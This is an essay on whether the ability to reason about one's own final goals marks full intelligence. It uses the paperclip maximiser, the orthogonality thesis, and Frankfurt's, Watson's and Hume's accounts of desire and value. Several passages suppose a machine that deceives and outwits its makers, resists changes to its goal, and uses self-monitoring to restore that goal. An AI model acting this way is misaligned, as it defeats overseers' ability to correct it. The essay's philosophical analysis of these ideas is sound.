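# Reasoning over one's own goals as a test of intelligence, and whether a paperclip maximiser would pass

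## The proposed test and the paperclip maximiser

Under the proposed goal-reasoning test, a system is intelligent in the full sense only if it can reason about its own goals, not just about how to reach them. Discussions of the test often use the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined, highly capable machine whose only ultimate goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It could design factories, trade on markets and outwit its makers without ever considering whether paperclips are worth having. People disagree about whether that omission would be a defect in its intelligence.

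### Three levels

A simple version of the proposal sorts intelligence into three levels. A level 1 system follows innate algorithms, which are fixed procedures it did not work out for itself. The usual example is a bacterium, which survives by inherited mechanisms. A level 2 system has an innate goal and finds new algorithms for reaching it. The paperclip maximiser belongs at this level because it can work out how to run a wire mill, but had the goal of making paperclips from the start. A level 3 system starts with neither algorithms nor goals and looks for both. Under this scheme, ethical questions apply only to level 3, presumably because only a level 3 system could have arrived at a different goal.

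The bacterium is a poor example of level 1, since bacteria signal to one another and cooperate in fairly complicated ways. A better example is a secure hash algorithm, which turns any file into a short fingerprint by the same steps every time. Levels 1 and 2 probably do not differ in kind, because a procedure for finding new procedures is itself an algorithm, and the maximiser must have started with such a procedure. The test depends only on the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

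The test takes from level 3 the necessary condition that a fully intelligent system must be able to reason about its own goals. A system with this ability may still fall short for other reasons. The test does not require a system to start blank, as level 3 would if read literally, because humans start with hunger, fear and attachment already in place and would all fail.

The three-level scheme counts the maximiser as intelligent, since it reaches Level 2, though not in the highest way. Other writers are stricter. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) compared a chess engine with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that thinks as people do. He wrote that every advance in chess engines since Alan Turing's design of 1948 came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a goal it cannot alter.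 An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose not to win, or decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting continuation instead. For Deutsch, objectives are ideas like any others, which a thinker creates during its search and keeps improving. He was blunter in an earlier essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, writing that programmers who make a program's thinking incapable of violating predetermined constraints are removing the defining attribute of an intelligent being, which he identifies as creativity. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a forum post of 2023, also denies general intelligence to a machine that cannot question its goal.

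Deutsch later restated this view, describing human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's article *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He was responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had proposed his own test, in which a future model solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

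The chess engine is a slightly unfair comparison, though. It cannot refuse to play, but it also cannot drive a car or hold a conversation, so a reader who agrees that it is not a general intelligence may be reacting to its narrowness. Narrowness cannot explain the same verdict on the paperclip maximiser, which by stipulation can do all these other things. The only thing it could lack is some relation to its own goal.

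### The vocabulary of goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Someone who buys a bus ticket to visit an old friend wants the visit for its own sake and the ticket only as a way to get there, so they would stop wanting the ticket if the friend offered a lift. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Paperclips are instrumental for nearly everyone who buys them, but the maximiser is unusual in wanting them for their own sake.

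The test has to concern final goals. If reasoning about instrumental goals were enough, the maximiser would pass easily, because anything that plans has to revise its instrumental goals, as a traveller does when a road is closed.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent can prefer the outcome with the higher number. Suppose a diner gives curry a 10, pasta a 7 and a cold sandwich a 2. With all three on the table she takes the curry. If the curry house has only an even chance of being open, and she will end up with the sandwich if it is shut, then going there is worth half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6, and she does better to stay in and cook pasta. In general an agent of this kind chooses the action $a$ that makes the following sum largest, where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $u(o)$ is the number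 the utility function gives to that outcome:

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

For a paperclip maximiser, $u(o)$ is the number of paperclips in $o$. The machine uses all of its intelligence in the rest of the formula, to think of actions and estimate their consequences, and nothing in the formula evaluates $u$ itself.

A fixed-objective optimiser is a system that selects actions by how well they serve one objective, and its design gives it no standard for judging that objective. For example, a satellite navigation device set to find the fastest route compares thousands of routes and recalculates when the driver misses a turning, but it cannot work out that the driver would be happier on the coast road. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has pointed out that people who call self-driving cars or weapon systems "autonomous" usually assume this arrangement, in which the machine chooses its own course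 of action and a set purpose determines which courses are appropriate.

### Where the paperclip maximiser comes from

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the paperclip maximiser to make two points about superintelligence. By superintelligence he meant a mind far better than even the most gifted people at almost everything, and he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among the things it would be better at. His first point, made in a list of ways such a mind might differ from ours, was that it need not have humanlike motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or it might have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to alter that goal. His second point was that well-meaning programmers might make a mistake in designing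 the goal system, and the resulting machine might turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

It is less clear who first thought of paperclips. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the idea on the extropians' mailing list. Readers have also disagreed about the lesson. Many took the story to be about people who ask for paperclips and get far too many. According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a machine whose designers aim at some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on an objective that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The difference matters to engineers who want to prevent the accident, but it makes little difference to the goal-reasoning test, because in neither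 version does the machine arrive at its goal by thinking about what would be worth pursuing.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalised the paperclip example into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, a possible agent can sit at almost any point. Alongside paperclips, Bostrom gave the examples of a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates the decimals of pi for ever. He remarked that goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

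Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complicated motives, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limited the thesis to which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, leaving open how hard any of them would be to build.

In the thesis, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He distinguished this from rationality in any richer sense with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this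 irrational. Bostrom took no side, but said the man could still be superb at working out how to get what he wants, and so be intelligent in the sense the thesis uses.

His reason for the narrow definition was practical. Someone forecasting what a powerful machine will do needs to know how good it is at reaching its goals, and a machine could fail every richer standard of reason and still have a very large effect on the world. The definition therefore suits forecasters, but it is much less helpful to anyone who wants to know what intelligence is, because it counts a paperclip maximiser that plans superbly as highly intelligent whatever its attitude to paperclips. It is also a good deal narrower than the account of superintelligence in the 2003 paper, which included general wisdom.

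### An earlier relative of the test

The idea that an intelligent being needs some control over its goals is older than the paperclip example. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) started from the claim that many people would call a dog, or even a worm, intelligent but not a chess computer, although no dog can play chess. They argued that the computer lacks autonomy, which means having the right kinds of goals and being able to select among them. They offered no survey of what people would say, so their claim about usage is an educated guess.

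They had to decide which kinds of goals autonomy requires. They used the AI researcher Allen Newell's definition, on which a goal consists of the system's current state and a set of final states that does not include it. They concluded that it does not matter whether a goal is built in or acquired later. The operating system UNIX acquires a goal whenever a user starts a new process, and few would call UNIX autonomous. Nor does it matter whether the system produced the goal itself, since a program could generate goals at random. They thought that a person who chooses between watching television at home and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, even if both wishes already existed.

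They think it matters that the system has several top-level goals, which do not exist merely to serve some other goal. Some of these should also be homeostatic, meaning that the system has to maintain a condition and never finishes the job. In their example, a child whose mother asks him to do the dishes is done when the sink is empty, whereas a maid who must always keep clean dishes in the cupboard has to start again after every meal.

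Covrigaru and Lindsay did not require new goals because, they argued, a goal in a deterministic system can only come from outside or arise as a subgoal of an existing one, so the system's initial structure in some way determines every goal it will ever have. A system with no built-in goals would only react to goals that others set. If they are right, a machine with no preset goals, as the literal version of level 3 requires, would never start acting on its own.

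The paperclip maximiser does rather well on much of their list. It lasts a long time, copes with changing surroundings, always has something left to do, and needs no outside control. But it fails on what they considered the strongest objection to chess programs, which is that a program with a "one-track mind" has nothing to choose between. It isn't obvious that adding a second top-level goal, such as making staples, would fix this. If the machine's utility function simply adds staples to paperclips, an observer could equally describe it as having one goal with two parts.

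Their standard is also less demanding than the goal-reasoning test. A machine could select among its goals by a fixed rule, such as always turning to the one it had neglected longest, without considering whether any of them was worth having.

### Three questions

Arguments about the maximiser often conflate several separate questions, including whether the machine can reason about its goal and whether it would change the goal if it did. A woman may think hard about her wish to have children and still want them just as much, so being able to examine a goal does not guarantee changing it. A machine could also acquire a new goal without any reasoning, through a programmer's edit or a damaged memory chip. One familiar argument, that a maximiser would have to stop being one if it seriously asked why it makes paperclips, is about the second question.

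The third question is whether the answers to the other two bear on how intelligent the machine is. Two people could agree on everything the maximiser can and will do and still disagree about this, because the answer depends on what they mean by intelligence. It is no under Bostrom's definition of intelligence and yes under Deutsch's account of what an intelligent being is, and neither answer requires examining the machine.

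## What counts as reasoning over one's own goals

Whether a paperclip maximiser can reason about its own goal depends on what counts as such reasoning. The term "reasoning over one's own goals" covers at least five operations: planning subgoals, representing one's final goal as a goal, arbitrating between several final goals, evaluating a final goal, and revising it and acting on the result. People who argue about the maximiser often have different operations in mind, so they may disagree about whether it can reason about its goal even when they agree on which operations it can perform.

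### The five operations

A doctor might want to be the best surgeon in her city for its own sake. She would be pleased if it made her rich, but she would still want it if it didn't.

Planning subgoals means working out which instrumental goals would serve a final goal, and adding, dropping or reordering them as circumstances change. The surgeon decides that she needs experience of pancreatic operations, so she applies to a hospital that does a lot of them, and when it turns her down she applies to another. The second application is the best evidence of planning, since a system following a fixed list of steps would have stopped or kept applying to the first hospital. She can do all this without thinking about the ambition itself.

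A system represents its final goal as a goal when it has a description of the goal as something it is pursuing and can use that description in further reasoning. Having the goal is not enough. When a colleague asks the surgeon why she turned away a man whose operation had a poor chance of success, she realises that she was protecting her record because she wants to be the best. She can now predict that she will be jealous if the hospital hires somebody brilliant, and she can work out how she would have treated the man if she had wanted something else. Such predictions and what-ifs are good evidence that a system represents its goal. Stating the goal is much weaker evidence, because a doll with a recording inside could do that.

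Arbitrating means deciding how much of one final goal to give up for another when the agent can't fully achieve both, or deciding what a vague goal means. The surgeon also wants to bring up her son, again for its own sake, and the hospital has offered her extra operating time on Saturdays. She has to decide what "best" means, too. If it means having the lowest death rate, she was right to turn the man away, but if it means doing the hardest operations well, she should have taken him. In both cases her existing goals leave open a question she has to settle before she can finish planning.

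Sensible trade-offs in unfamiliar conflicts are some evidence that an agent is arbitrating between its goals, but they could also come from fixed weights on those goals, in which case whoever set the weights did the arbitrating. It is better evidence if the agent gives reasons for the trade-off and adjusts them when the case changes. Even the maximiser might have to reason about its goal, since "as many paperclips as possible" does not specify whether to count a clip that is too big to hold paper or one that will soon rust away.

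Evaluating a final goal means asking whether it is worth pursuing, and judging that by something other than how well pursuing it would serve the goal itself. Suppose a surgeon's final goal is to be the best surgeon in the city, and a younger surgeon joins her hospital and gets better results than she does in her own speciality. When she hears that one of his patients has gone home well, she notices that she is slightly disappointed, and wonders why it should matter that she is the best if the patients recover just the same. An observer could recognise this as evaluation because she weighs considerations for and against the ambition, and because she could have reached either verdict. She might have decided that people rarely get good at difficult things without wanting to be the best, and kept the ambition. It is hard to say whether she could do any of this without some further standard, such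 as concern for patients. If she relied on one, the ambition may never have been quite final.

Revising a final goal means dropping it, replacing it or giving it less weight because of an evaluation, and then acting accordingly. The surgeon does this if she starts sending the hardest cases to her younger colleague, which builds his reputation instead of hers, and uses the time she saves to teach. Her willingness to set back the old goal shows that she has changed it. She would be evaluating without revising if she decided that the ambition was silly but kept turning away risky patients.

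An agent can perform some of the five operations without performing all the earlier ones. An agent with one perfectly clear goal, for example, would have nothing to arbitrate but could still ask whether the goal was worth having. But evaluating a goal requires representing it, and revision, as defined here, requires evaluation.

### Frankfurt's addicts

A surgeon who goes on serving an ambition she has rejected resembles a character in Harry Frankfurt's paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. In his example, a physician who treats drug addicts thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he couldn't get any.

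Frankfurt used "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act. Someone has a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire to be his will. For example, a man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him. The physician has no such volition about the drug, because he wants only to feel the craving. For Frankfurt, an agent needs second-order volitions, not just second-order desires, to be a person. He admitted in a footnote that this use of "person" was somewhat arbitrary.

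Harry Frankfurt described three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always loses. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, so he can say with some justice that he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. As the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, the willing addict lacks free will because he would take the drug whatever he thought about wanting it, but he still acts freely.

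Frankfurt insisted that a wanton can be very good at reasoning about how to get what he wants and at choosing among the means. But he ignores whether his desires are desirable. The wanton sounds a lot like the paperclip maximiser, but two details complicate the comparison.

Frankfurt gave two possible explanations for the wanton addict's lack of concern. He may be unable to reflect, or he may be able to but indifferent to reflecting on his own motives. Because the goal-reasoning test is about what a system can do, the first addict would fail it but the second might pass. Watching a maximiser make paperclips for a thousand years without questioning that goal would not show which kind of wanton it was.

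The other is that second-order volitions are easy to form. Frankfurt wrote that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously, on any basis or none. Suppose the maximiser works out that there will be more paperclips if it goes on wanting paperclips. It will then want that desire to keep moving it. This is a second-order volition, so by Frankfurt's definition the maximiser is no longer a wanton. But it formed the volition by planning, without considering whether paperclips are worth having. A second-order volition is therefore poor evidence of evaluation. The unwilling addict is more useful to the test, because he shows that someone can reject a desire and still be unable to stop acting on it.

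Much later, Frankfurt (2005) described a simpler capacity in his lectures, people's ability to divide their own minds and make their thoughts and feelings objects of attention. He considered this more fundamental to our humanity than either reason or love. Of the five operations, it is closest to representing one's goal, and it makes evaluation possible but does not guarantee it.

### Watson's objection

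In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. If the unwilling addict wants to take the drug, wants to refrain, and also wants the second desire to prevail, the third desire is just one more in the conflict. He might not care whether it prevails, which would make him a wanton about his second-order desires, and the same could happen at every higher level.

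Frankfurt anticipated the regress, joking that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. He argued that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question about them. Watson thought this arbitrary because it amounted to declaring that the regress stops. He added that if commitment was what mattered, a person could commit directly to a course of action, and the second-order desire would play little role.

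Watson's objection seems right, and it matters for the goal-reasoning test. An engineer could give a machine a desire for paperclips, a desire to have that desire, and a hundred more levels of such desires, without the machine reasoning about any of them.

Watson's own account depends on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may feel a strong desire to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, although he sees nothing good in doing it. His values are the aims and principles that he would say, when calm and not deceiving himself, make for a good and defensible life. He is unfree when his desires move him independently of his values.

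To explain where values come from, Watson contrasted David Hume's picture of reason with Plato's. On Hume's picture, reason works out how to satisfy existing preferences, as the paperclip maximiser does. On Plato's, reason also decides what is worth preferring. Reason must do this to evaluate a final goal, such as the one in the maximiser's utility function.

Watson also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed how people usually deliberate. In Watson's view, they start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, often including ones they had never wanted before, and their wants follow from the answer. They don't start by surveying their desires and choosing a favourite. The surgeon could begin by asking whether it matters who operates on a patient, which is a question about surgery and not about herself. Counting such questions as reasoning over one's goals helps unreflective people,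 who might otherwise do badly on the test. But she does have to connect the answer to her ambition eventually. If she agreed that it made no difference who operated, and never noticed that she had built her career on the opposite assumption, she would not have evaluated her goal.

Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Bas Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. His new account treated identification as a kind of decision. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his comparison with someone who checks a sum repeatedly and eventually settles on an answer. She could check again, but if she has no remaining doubt about it, stopping isn't arbitrary. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan likewise presents wholeheartedness, or the absence of inner division about a desire, as Frankfurt's way of ending the climb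 to higher levels.

This is a better answer to the regress, but it doesn't restore the link with evaluation. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Frankfurt said in a still later reply to Watson that identifying with a desire means accepting it, and that a person can accept a desire she doesn't approve of or thinks trivial. Watson also changed his position, according to the same notes, and admitted that people sometimes act freely on something they don't value most. Someone who eats a third slice of cake, knowing it's a bad idea, may be doing exactly what she wants. So a goal can be fully an agent's own without the agent having judged it worthwhile. If a machine were wholehearted about paperclips, that would settle Frankfurt's question of whether the goal was its own, but not whether the machine had judged it worthwhile.

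### Where a machine might do this reasoning

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, proposed an architecture for a humanlike agent in *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (1998). The agent has many independent motives, which keep changing, in a world it can only partly predict. Its reactive mechanisms respond directly to events. The surgeon relies on these when she clamps a spurting artery before she has time to think. Deliberative mechanisms work out what would happen if the agent did one thing or another. She uses them when she considers which vessel to tie off next and what could go wrong. Meta-management mechanisms monitor the agent's own internal processes and redirect them. She uses these if she notices that she has been thinking about her record instead of the patient for ten minutes, and pulls her attention back.

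The layers run at the same time, and alarm mechanisms can interrupt any of them. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) gave meta-management the task of controlling when alarms get through, for instance by raising the threshold for interruptions. He also described control states, such as grief, jealousy and obsessive ambition, that can lie dormant for a long time and reawaken easily. The surgeon may have sincerely given up her ambition and still find it driving her decisions again on the day her colleague wins a prize. In an agent built like this, revising a goal might take years of repeated effort and be much harder than changing a line of code.

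The paper also discusses what Sloman called "meta-semantic competence", the ability to represent things that themselves represent something, such as beliefs, plans and goals. Suppose a man believes that there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. His neighbour can represent this goal accurately, and predict what the man will do, without believing in fairies or wanting to please them. Sloman suggested that a machine could do this by keeping such representations separate from its own beliefs and goals, which it would also need to do when telling stories or imagining how things might have gone.

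The same ability can apply to oneself. Sloman distinguished trivial introspection, such as a program checking the contents of a register, from self-observation that uses concepts such as belief and goal and stores the results in a form the system can use for many purposes. A maximiser would need only trivial introspection to print its objective on request. Self-observation can also be wrong. Sloman compared the claim that people cannot be mistaken about how things seem to them with the claim that a voltmeter cannot be mistaken about what voltage it reports. Both claims are true, but how things seem and what the voltmeter reports can still be incorrect. The surgeon might say that she wants only to help her patients and be wrong.

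An agent with a meta-management layer could use it to evaluate its goals, but may use it only for other purposes. Sloman described a program that Catriona Kennedy wrote for her doctorate, in which several monitors guard a computer system against intruders. The monitors also check one another, and when one finds an anomaly, it restores the original code. All of this self-monitoring and self-repair returns the system to its original design. A paperclip maximiser could have an excellent meta-management layer of this kind and use it to detect and reverse any loss of interest in paperclips.

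There is a similar gap in a well-known remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that an inherent property of intelligence is that "it can jump out of the task which it is performing" and look for patterns in what it has done. A blog post called *AGI* (2024) quotes the remark and adds that for intelligence to be general, the jump must be possible in all directions. That would include jumping out of one's final goal, but Hofstadter's sentence does not go that far. He thought the drive to jump out of a system lay behind progress in art and music, as well as radio and television commercials.

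Hofstadter's remark about jumping out of a task counts against the maximiser only if the task includes its final goal. Hofstadter himself pointed out that a chess program that resigns a hopeless position has stopped playing chess but is still doing what its programmers told it to do. Similarly, a maximiser might notice that its search for iron ore was repeating itself, abandon mining and start melting down cars. It would have left the task of mining but would still be making paperclips, and good planners make jumps like this all the time.

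### Recognising a goal and judging it

These distinctions help in assessing one argument against the maximiser, that nothing limited to making paperclips could be intelligent because it couldn't recognise the abstract concept of a goal. According to this argument, a machine must understand abstract words such as "goal" and "good" to hold an ordinary conversation, so it would understand somebody who said it would be good to stop making paperclips. People who understand such advice and trust the person giving it often take it, so a machine with the same understanding should also be open to persuasion. If nothing could ever persuade it, it must lack the concepts.

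People who argue this way sometimes add the example of a magic wand that turns whatever it touches to gold. The wand is extremely effective and obviously not intelligent. But the example has the same weakness as the comparison with a chess engine, because the wand can do only one thing.

The claim about concepts is hard to believe of the maximiser in the story. To buy wire cheaply, it needs to know that one supplier wants to retire next year and that another wants to keep his workers on. To outwit its makers, it needs to know what they want and how they would react if they learned what it wants, so it has to describe itself as something that is trying to make paperclips. A simpler optimiser could have a goal without any description of it, but a machine that can negotiate and deceive almost certainly has such a description.

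The argument wrongly treats recognising a goal and judging it as one ability. The neighbour understands what the man with the fairies wants without coming to want it himself. The maximiser could likewise understand the advice to stop in full detail and carry on. To be open to persuasion, it would have to treat the advice as relevant to whether paperclips are worth making (evaluation) and then let the answer change what it does (revision). Neither follows from knowing what a goal is. The argument could be repaired by adding that nobody fully understands the word "good" without being moved by it, but that is a disputed claim about ethics, and conversational ability doesn't establish it.

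The usual reply is that the maximiser knows what a goal is but doesn't care about anything except paperclips. This is a fair answer to this argument, but it covers only the second of the five operations, so it doesn't show that the machine can reason about its goal in every sense that matters.

### Three versions of the test

The goal-reasoning test can be weak, middle or strong, depending on how many of the operations it demands.

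The weak version requires a system to plan subgoals and to represent its final goal as a goal. This is roughly the minimum that could count as reasoning about a goal and not only about how to reach it. A system passes if it can use a description of its own goal to predict its behaviour, or to work out what it would do with a different goal, even if it never evaluates whether the goal is good.

The middle version adds arbitration and evaluation. The system must be able to resolve conflicts between its final goals, if it has more than one, and decide what a goal means when that is unclear. It must also be able to judge whether a final goal is worth pursuing, and the judgment must be able to go against the goal. It need not be able to act on that judgment. The unwilling addict passes this version if his hatred of the addiction rests on reasons, such as what he has seen it do to his family, and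 isn't just another craving.

The strong version requires all five, so a system must also be able to revise a final goal because of its evaluation and act on the result. Deutsch's imagined AGI, which can decide in the middle of a chess game that winning is not worth it, would pass. The requirement has to be the ability to revise, because otherwise anyone who examined a goal and found it good would fail. The surgeon passes even if she keeps her ambition, as long as she would have acted differently had she decided against it. The unwilling addict fails for the drug but may pass for his other goals, so the strong version also has to specify whether a system must be able to revise all of its final goals or only some.

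## Whether final goals can be reasoned about at all

To pass the middle or strong version of the test, a system must judge whether a final goal is worth pursuing. According to a long tradition in philosophy and economics, nobody can do this by reasoning. If that is right, the paperclip maximiser is no more defective than any other reasoner for failing to do it.

### The regress objection

A level 3 system starts without goals and looks for some, but it is hard to say what criterion it should use to choose between them. One answer is that the system defines the criterion itself, but this does not explain how. If it picks a criterion at random, it might as well have picked its goal at random. If it uses a further criterion, it must have got that one from somewhere. And if its design inclines it towards one criterion, such as novelty, then it had something like a preset goal all along, which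 level 3 rules out.

The same problem arises for agents that already have goals:

1. To judge whether a final goal is worth pursuing, an agent needs a standard, which it must have before it starts and which must be separate from the goal.
2. The standard is either another of the agent's goals or something the agent does not care about, and something it does not care about gives it no reason to change.
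3. If the standard is another goal, the agent can ask whether that goal is worth pursuing too, and needs a further standard to answer.
4. The agent cannot go on like this for ever, and it gains nothing by coming back round to a goal it has already used.
5. So every chain of evaluation ends in a goal that the agent has not evaluated.

Suppose a man decides to keep collecting stamps because it keeps him in touch with his brother. If a friend asks why that matters, he may say that he cares about his family. If the friend asks why again, he will probably have nothing to add. Watson's regress concerned desires about desires, but this regress of reasons would arise even if the man had no such desires.

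### Hume and Simon

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason and passion do not fight for control of us, contrary to the common opinion that they do and that a virtuous person lets reason win. As the philosopher G. J. Mattey explains in his notes on the section, Hume held that only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse to act. Hume thought that reason produces no impulses, so the contrary impulse must come from another passion. For example, a man who wants a second helping may work out that it will make him ill, but this holds him back only because he dislikes being ill. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions". *Against All Reason?* (Finlay 2023) summarises this view as the claim that practical reason is just reasoning about facts in the service of desire.

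Hume's argument about impulses supports the second half of premise 2, but it covers only what can move people to act. Someone could still conclude that a goal is worthless and keep pursuing it, as the unwilling addict does. The argument therefore counts more against the strong version of the test than against the middle version, which requires only a verdict on the goal.

Hume's other argument also threatens the verdict. A belief is supposed to match the world, but a passion isn't. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, give the example of someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. Noticing that she hasn't yet been shopping gives her no reason to drop the intention, though she ought to drop a belief that she had been. Hume argued that because a passion does not represent how things are, it cannot be false, so reason has nothing to correct. He accepted the consequence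 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On his view, we can criticise a passion as unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads to a poor choice of means, and even then the fault, strictly speaking, is in the judgment.

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI, reached a similar view from logic. In *Reason in Human Affairs*, Simon (1983) pointed out that reasoning cannot reach conclusions without premises. To conclude that one ought to do something, a person needs at least one premise containing an "ought", because no accepted rule of inference produces an "ought" from facts alone. Proving that premise requires another of the same kind. Simon compared reason to a hired gun, which will work for any goal, good or bad.

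Simon recommended reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as if preparing for a debate. Many of Hitler's supposed facts are false, especially his claims about Jews and Marxists. But Simon thought that if a reader accepted them for the sake of argument, much of the Nazi programme would follow from the goal of making the German people safe and prosperous, which few would object to in itself. Better facts would answer that part of the book, but they would not settle whose welfare matters, who counts as "we", or what "we" may do to everyone else. Simon regarded that as a basic conflict of values, and concluded that people's main protection against Nazism had been contrary beliefs and values, and could not have been reason.

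Simon accepted that people can argue about a value if pursuing it affects their other values, if they acquired it, or if it serves something more ultimate. For example, a student may do better to borrow money and finish her degree than to live within her income. These conditions cover most of what people ordinarily call their goals. Simon's scepticism, like that of other instrumentalists, applies to the values that remain, which serve nothing more ultimate.

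Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, likewise usually takes the agent's utility function as given. In a passage quoted by Schmidtz (2008) in *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher Michael Resnik wrote that individual decision theory recognises no distinction between the goals of killing oneself, being a sadist, making a million dollars and being a missionary.

Simon's argument may prove too much. He applied it to facts as well as values, since no number of white swans can guarantee that the next one won't be black, and reason cannot prove its own rules of inference without assuming something. Yet people still evaluate beliefs by checking them against other beliefs they take for granted. If they can reason about swans from unproved premises, it isn't clear why they can't reason about goals the same way. Simon did see a difference between the two cases, because people broadly agree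 on the rules for reasoning about facts but have failed for centuries to agree on rules for reasoning about values. That disagreement is a good reason to expect arguments about goals to go badly, but it doesn't make them impossible.

The regress therefore shows only that an agent cannot justify all its goals starting from none. The stamp collector still evaluated his stamp collecting, even though he did not question the importance of his family. Several philosophers think the argument fails even for the last goal in the chain, but they disagree about which premise is wrong.

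### Filling in a vague goal

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai titled a 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* counts him among the few philosophers for whom all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. This view sounds extreme but has some merit. If a woman is thinking of taking a bus to visit her aunt in hospital, which bus goes there is a factual question, and her practical question is whether to visit.

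The philosopher David Wiggins noticed that people often start with a very vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. They have to decide what would count as one before they can work out how to get it. Suppose a couple who want an interesting holiday are considering a week of museums in Rome. As they talk, they realise that they have hardly had a proper conversation since their children were born, and that a week of museums wouldn't give them one. They decide that a walking holiday would be more interesting. They now want something specific that neither wanted that morning, and they can explain why.

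The couple could also have tossed a coin, so this account has to explain what makes one way of filling in a goal more reasonable than another. Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, offers an answer based on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom. A person should choose the version of the goal that fits best with all her other ends, and trained perception of the situation helps her notice which ends those are. The walking holiday fits better with their marriage, and perhaps with their budget too.

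This contradicts premise 1, because the couple did not have a finished standard before they began. Part of their standard came from the vague goal itself, since a week at home painting the spare room would not have counted as an interesting holiday.

An instrumentalist can reply that this is a slightly unusual kind of means-end reasoning. Schmidtz describes someone who wants aerobic exercise and goes for a two-mile run. The run is the exercise rather than a cause of it. He could use a stationary bicycle instead, and might choose between them by asking which is easier on his knees and whether the bicycle will wake the neighbours. His goal of getting exercise doesn't change while he decides.

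The reply works well for exercise, which is already a fairly clear goal. It works less well for a goal like living a good life, where specifying the goal determines most of what the person will go on to care about. But the reply is right that deciding what a goal means is arbitration. The couple never asked whether an interesting holiday was worth having, and specification needs something more to evaluate that. Richardson (1994) argues that people can determine even their final ends rationally, and his dissertation extends the search for the best fit to the ultimate end itself. The evaluation then depends on how a person's ends fit together.

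### Wanting to have goals

Kate, an imaginary surgeon in Schmidtz's essay, had no idea as a teenager what to do with her life, but she knew she wanted to do something. She settled on medicine and came to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends.

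Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be only a means to having a career, because a person's reasons for choosing a goal can differ from her reasons for pursuing it afterwards. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it would be odd to infer that he will lose interest in writing when he retires. If Kate had gone into surgery only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. By contrast, her goal of settling on a career disappears because she has achieved it, and her reasons for operating are unaffected.

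So a final goal can have a justification. On this account, people search for a career, a spouse and so on in order to find something to live for, and Schmidtz offers three models of how that goal is itself justified. The first takes the goal as given. The second justifies it by survival, because people who have something to live for are more likely to stay alive. The third adds that the goals a person has acquired come to justify survival, since she can't pursue them if she is dead. The reasons then form a circle, and every goal in the circle has a justification.

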